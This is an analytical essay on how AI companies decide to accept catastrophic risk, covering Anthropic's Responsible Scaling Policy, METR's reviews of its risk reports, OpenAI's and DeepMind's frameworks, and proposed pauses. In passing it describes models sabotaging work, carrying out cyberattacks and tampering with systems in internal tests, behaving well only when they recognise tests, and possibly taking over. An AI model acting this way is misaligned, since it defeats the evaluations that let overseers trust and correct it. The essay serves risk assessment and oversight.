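In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked participants in a forecasting tournament for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. A year later, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the highest answers raised the mean to 14.4%.

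Those surveys are old by the standards of AI, and more recent statements often come without a probability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Both could be right, because Christiano was describing where the current pace might lead and Amodei was describing what careful developers could achieve, but neither statement can be compared with a break-even probability.

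### Who accepts the risk

Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic assesses its models against a list of dangerous capabilities, one of which is automating research. Anthropic will treat a model as having this capability if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

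In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that showing this was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The company therefore wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It kept the model in use.

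Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may train or release. They then report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Those two bodies have to approve the assessment only if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company adds little to the danger its rivals create anyway.

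The marginal argument can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Suppose two companies can each gain 1 unit of benefit by building a dangerous system, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if one company builds and 2.05% if both do. If each expects the other to build, each can truthfully say that it adds only 0.5 units of expected loss, less than the 1 unit it gains, but together they gain 2 units and create an expected loss of 20.5.

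Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate research in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions reduce the risk at least as much as theirs. In other situations it may pause but doesn't have to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP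 v3.0* points out that even if Anthropic proceeds, it can use its published reports to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high.

Outsiders have little power under the policy. Anthropic must get an external review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusion. The reviewers can publish their criticism, but they can't stop a release. The Trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, but the policy doesn't require a model to stop running if the next report is late, so Anthropic's acceptance of a risk doesn't expire.

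OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. A group of staff advises, and the board can reverse the decision. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI used a "stop unless shown safe" default when choosing safeguards, but not when deciding whether to release the system.

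Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relied on "early warning" tests, which are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Once a model reached that level, a company governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that DeepMind made no allowance for a test that fails to raise the alert.

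At all three companies, then, the people who accept the risk also answer for the company's commercial success. The European Union adds some outside pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must say in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, passes with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for:

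- models that become more capable after the assessment
- tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do
- safeguards that people or models get around.

The companies choose the criteria and the size of the margin. The Code has no equivalent of the table of margin ratios that Benjamin and colleagues drew up from past rocket failures, so two companies could use very different margins and both claim to comply. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year. They must usually update the risk reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if something seriously undermines a report's case for safety. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for not complying.

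### The February 2026 report and its review

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first risk report under its rewritten policy. In one section, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that automated research could speed up progress in a field such as weapons development, or in AI itself, so much that it threatens international security before anyone has time to respond.

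The argument drew on a survey about how people used the model. Surveys had become more important because most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability no longer helped to rule anything out, as the model did so well on them. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the company's technical description of the model, in which estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

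METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all the work.

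METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

This was reasonable evidence about what the model could do, because many people were using it and anyone who had automated a field of research would have had good reason to say so. But most of this evidence came after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model.

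A period without major incidents is weaker evidence about rare events. In a separate review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. A model that caused serious harm only in unusual, high-stakes situations would probably also go those weeks without a major incident.

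METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that took those changes into account. METR's complaints about the survey remained. Both reviews covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The first assessed the report as it stood on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither review covered.

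The next report, in August, showed how quickly an assessment can go out of date. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company now believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. That rating covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

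Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against helping people make biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own February verdict as a result (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). As with the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the problem was outside the question the reviewers were examining, so a better survey would not have revealed it.

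### Whether to publish numbers or evidence

In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that gives their own views, Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking into a minefield, where a careful person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for the ones they still can't detect. The frameworks mostly addressed avoiding risks that companies can already detect, with very little on allowing for those they can't.

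Under one proposal, each company would publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, how often its tests miss a danger and how much risk it will accept, and would explain each figure. The figures could be guesses, as long as the company updates them.

Anthropic has since met part of this demand. Its rewritten policy requires it to assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. But its August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses its main claims in words rather than numbers. According to the report, the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and if they do, people are "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

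Two readers could accept both claims and reach opposite decisions. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves up to a 2% chance of catastrophe. The other might read them as 0.1% and 70%, which leaves at most 0.03%. If the break-even probability were one in a thousand, as at the facility, a 2% risk would be 20 times too high and a 0.03% risk would be acceptable.

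The claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely also rests on four weaker claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, as in the layered safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of the four. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

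A company could publish an upper limit on a risk, and its confidence in that limit, without claiming to know the average. Critics could then ask what evidence supports the limit. A developer could object that publishing numbers would only disguise guesswork. This is partly right, because the average of a wide range depends heavily on weights that nobody can defend.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become able to overpower governments or humanity. She finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, so she wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of their raw evidence before people try to audit those claims.

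Publishing it would let rival companies copy safety methods that work. It would also let outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, judge the evaluators as well as the companies. When METR reviewed the February report, for example, Anthropic gave it extra material that the public has not seen, so readers have to take some of METR's judgement on trust.

Cotra accepts that some companies will proceed, and does not conclude that they must stop at once. She wants them to slow down as far as safety requires while researchers work towards shared standards that governments can enforce. Someone who applied the test for refusal strictly would want them to stop, because a company that cannot bound a risk for the next few months cannot say how large a risk it is accepting.

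### The case for going ahead

Amodei argues that the size of the risk from building AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks a well-run company can pull its rivals towards better practices. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits in medicine and science. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also says that building the technology too fast would be reckless.

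Amodei in effect claims that refusal also has a bad worst case. If one country's companies stop and a less careful developer takes the lead, the danger remains. This argument is strongest against one company stopping alone and weaker against an agreement that also binds its rivals. Such an agreement is how people can keep the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is far too short to allow this.

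Lifland and Amodei agree that refusing a risk can have downsides when a developer has rivals. They disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether an agreement is feasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also questions the first point, and objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if the company named the evidence that would convince it.

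### What each wait would teach

Amodei proposes slowing down without stopping. He wants a law barring companies, for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

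Lifland's group estimated how much each wait would delay later events. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the two waiting periods assume that companies keep to these waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait | What stops | Modelled effect | What people could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six weeks | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Whether new security and alignment work meets Anthropic's standard |
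| 14 days | Using a new Anthropic model to improve later ones | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Whether the model has faults that show up often in tests |
| 60 to 90 days | The same, at all frontier companies | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | What a short outside review finds |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay's value depends mainly on what people do with the six weeks, so two or three days is a poor measure of it. Engineers can improve the security of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without training a new model. If they succeed, the delay will have reduced the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

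The criteria for success are less clear. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. That sets a review date, but Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. It would help to answer that question if Anthropic published a list of the changes it required and showed which ones it had made by January.

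Two weeks is long enough to find common faults. If a new model does something dangerous at random in one of every 10,000 tasks, the rule of three implies that monitoring 30,000 tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a company can run that many in two weeks. But if the model misbehaves only on tasks it does not identify as tests, more tests of the same kind won't help, even if they fill a 90-day wait. Investigators would need other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings.

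Fourteen days is too short for most outside reviews. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report, and METR's review of the February report covered a version from late April. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a review that began as soon as training finished. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR and other organisations and given them access much like that of employees. These evaluators could start sooner than reviewers who have to wait for a written report.

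In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These figures come from the same group's model as Lifland's estimates, so they are not independent support for those estimates. Gould and Bostock compare their figures with Amodei's hope that slowing down might gain a year or two.

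The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks any such slowdown is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. Slowing down does help a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake in time. For AI, the benefit of slowing down depends on whether tests can reveal a dangerous model before people use it to build the next one. Neither the companies nor their critics can yet show how much warning they would get.

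Anthropic could make the 14-day wait more useful by stating beforehand which test results would extend it. As Häggström quotes the commitment, the restriction covers only the first 14 days, so on the fifteenth day the company would be free to start using the model to improve its successor, even if evaluators were still investigating an alarm.
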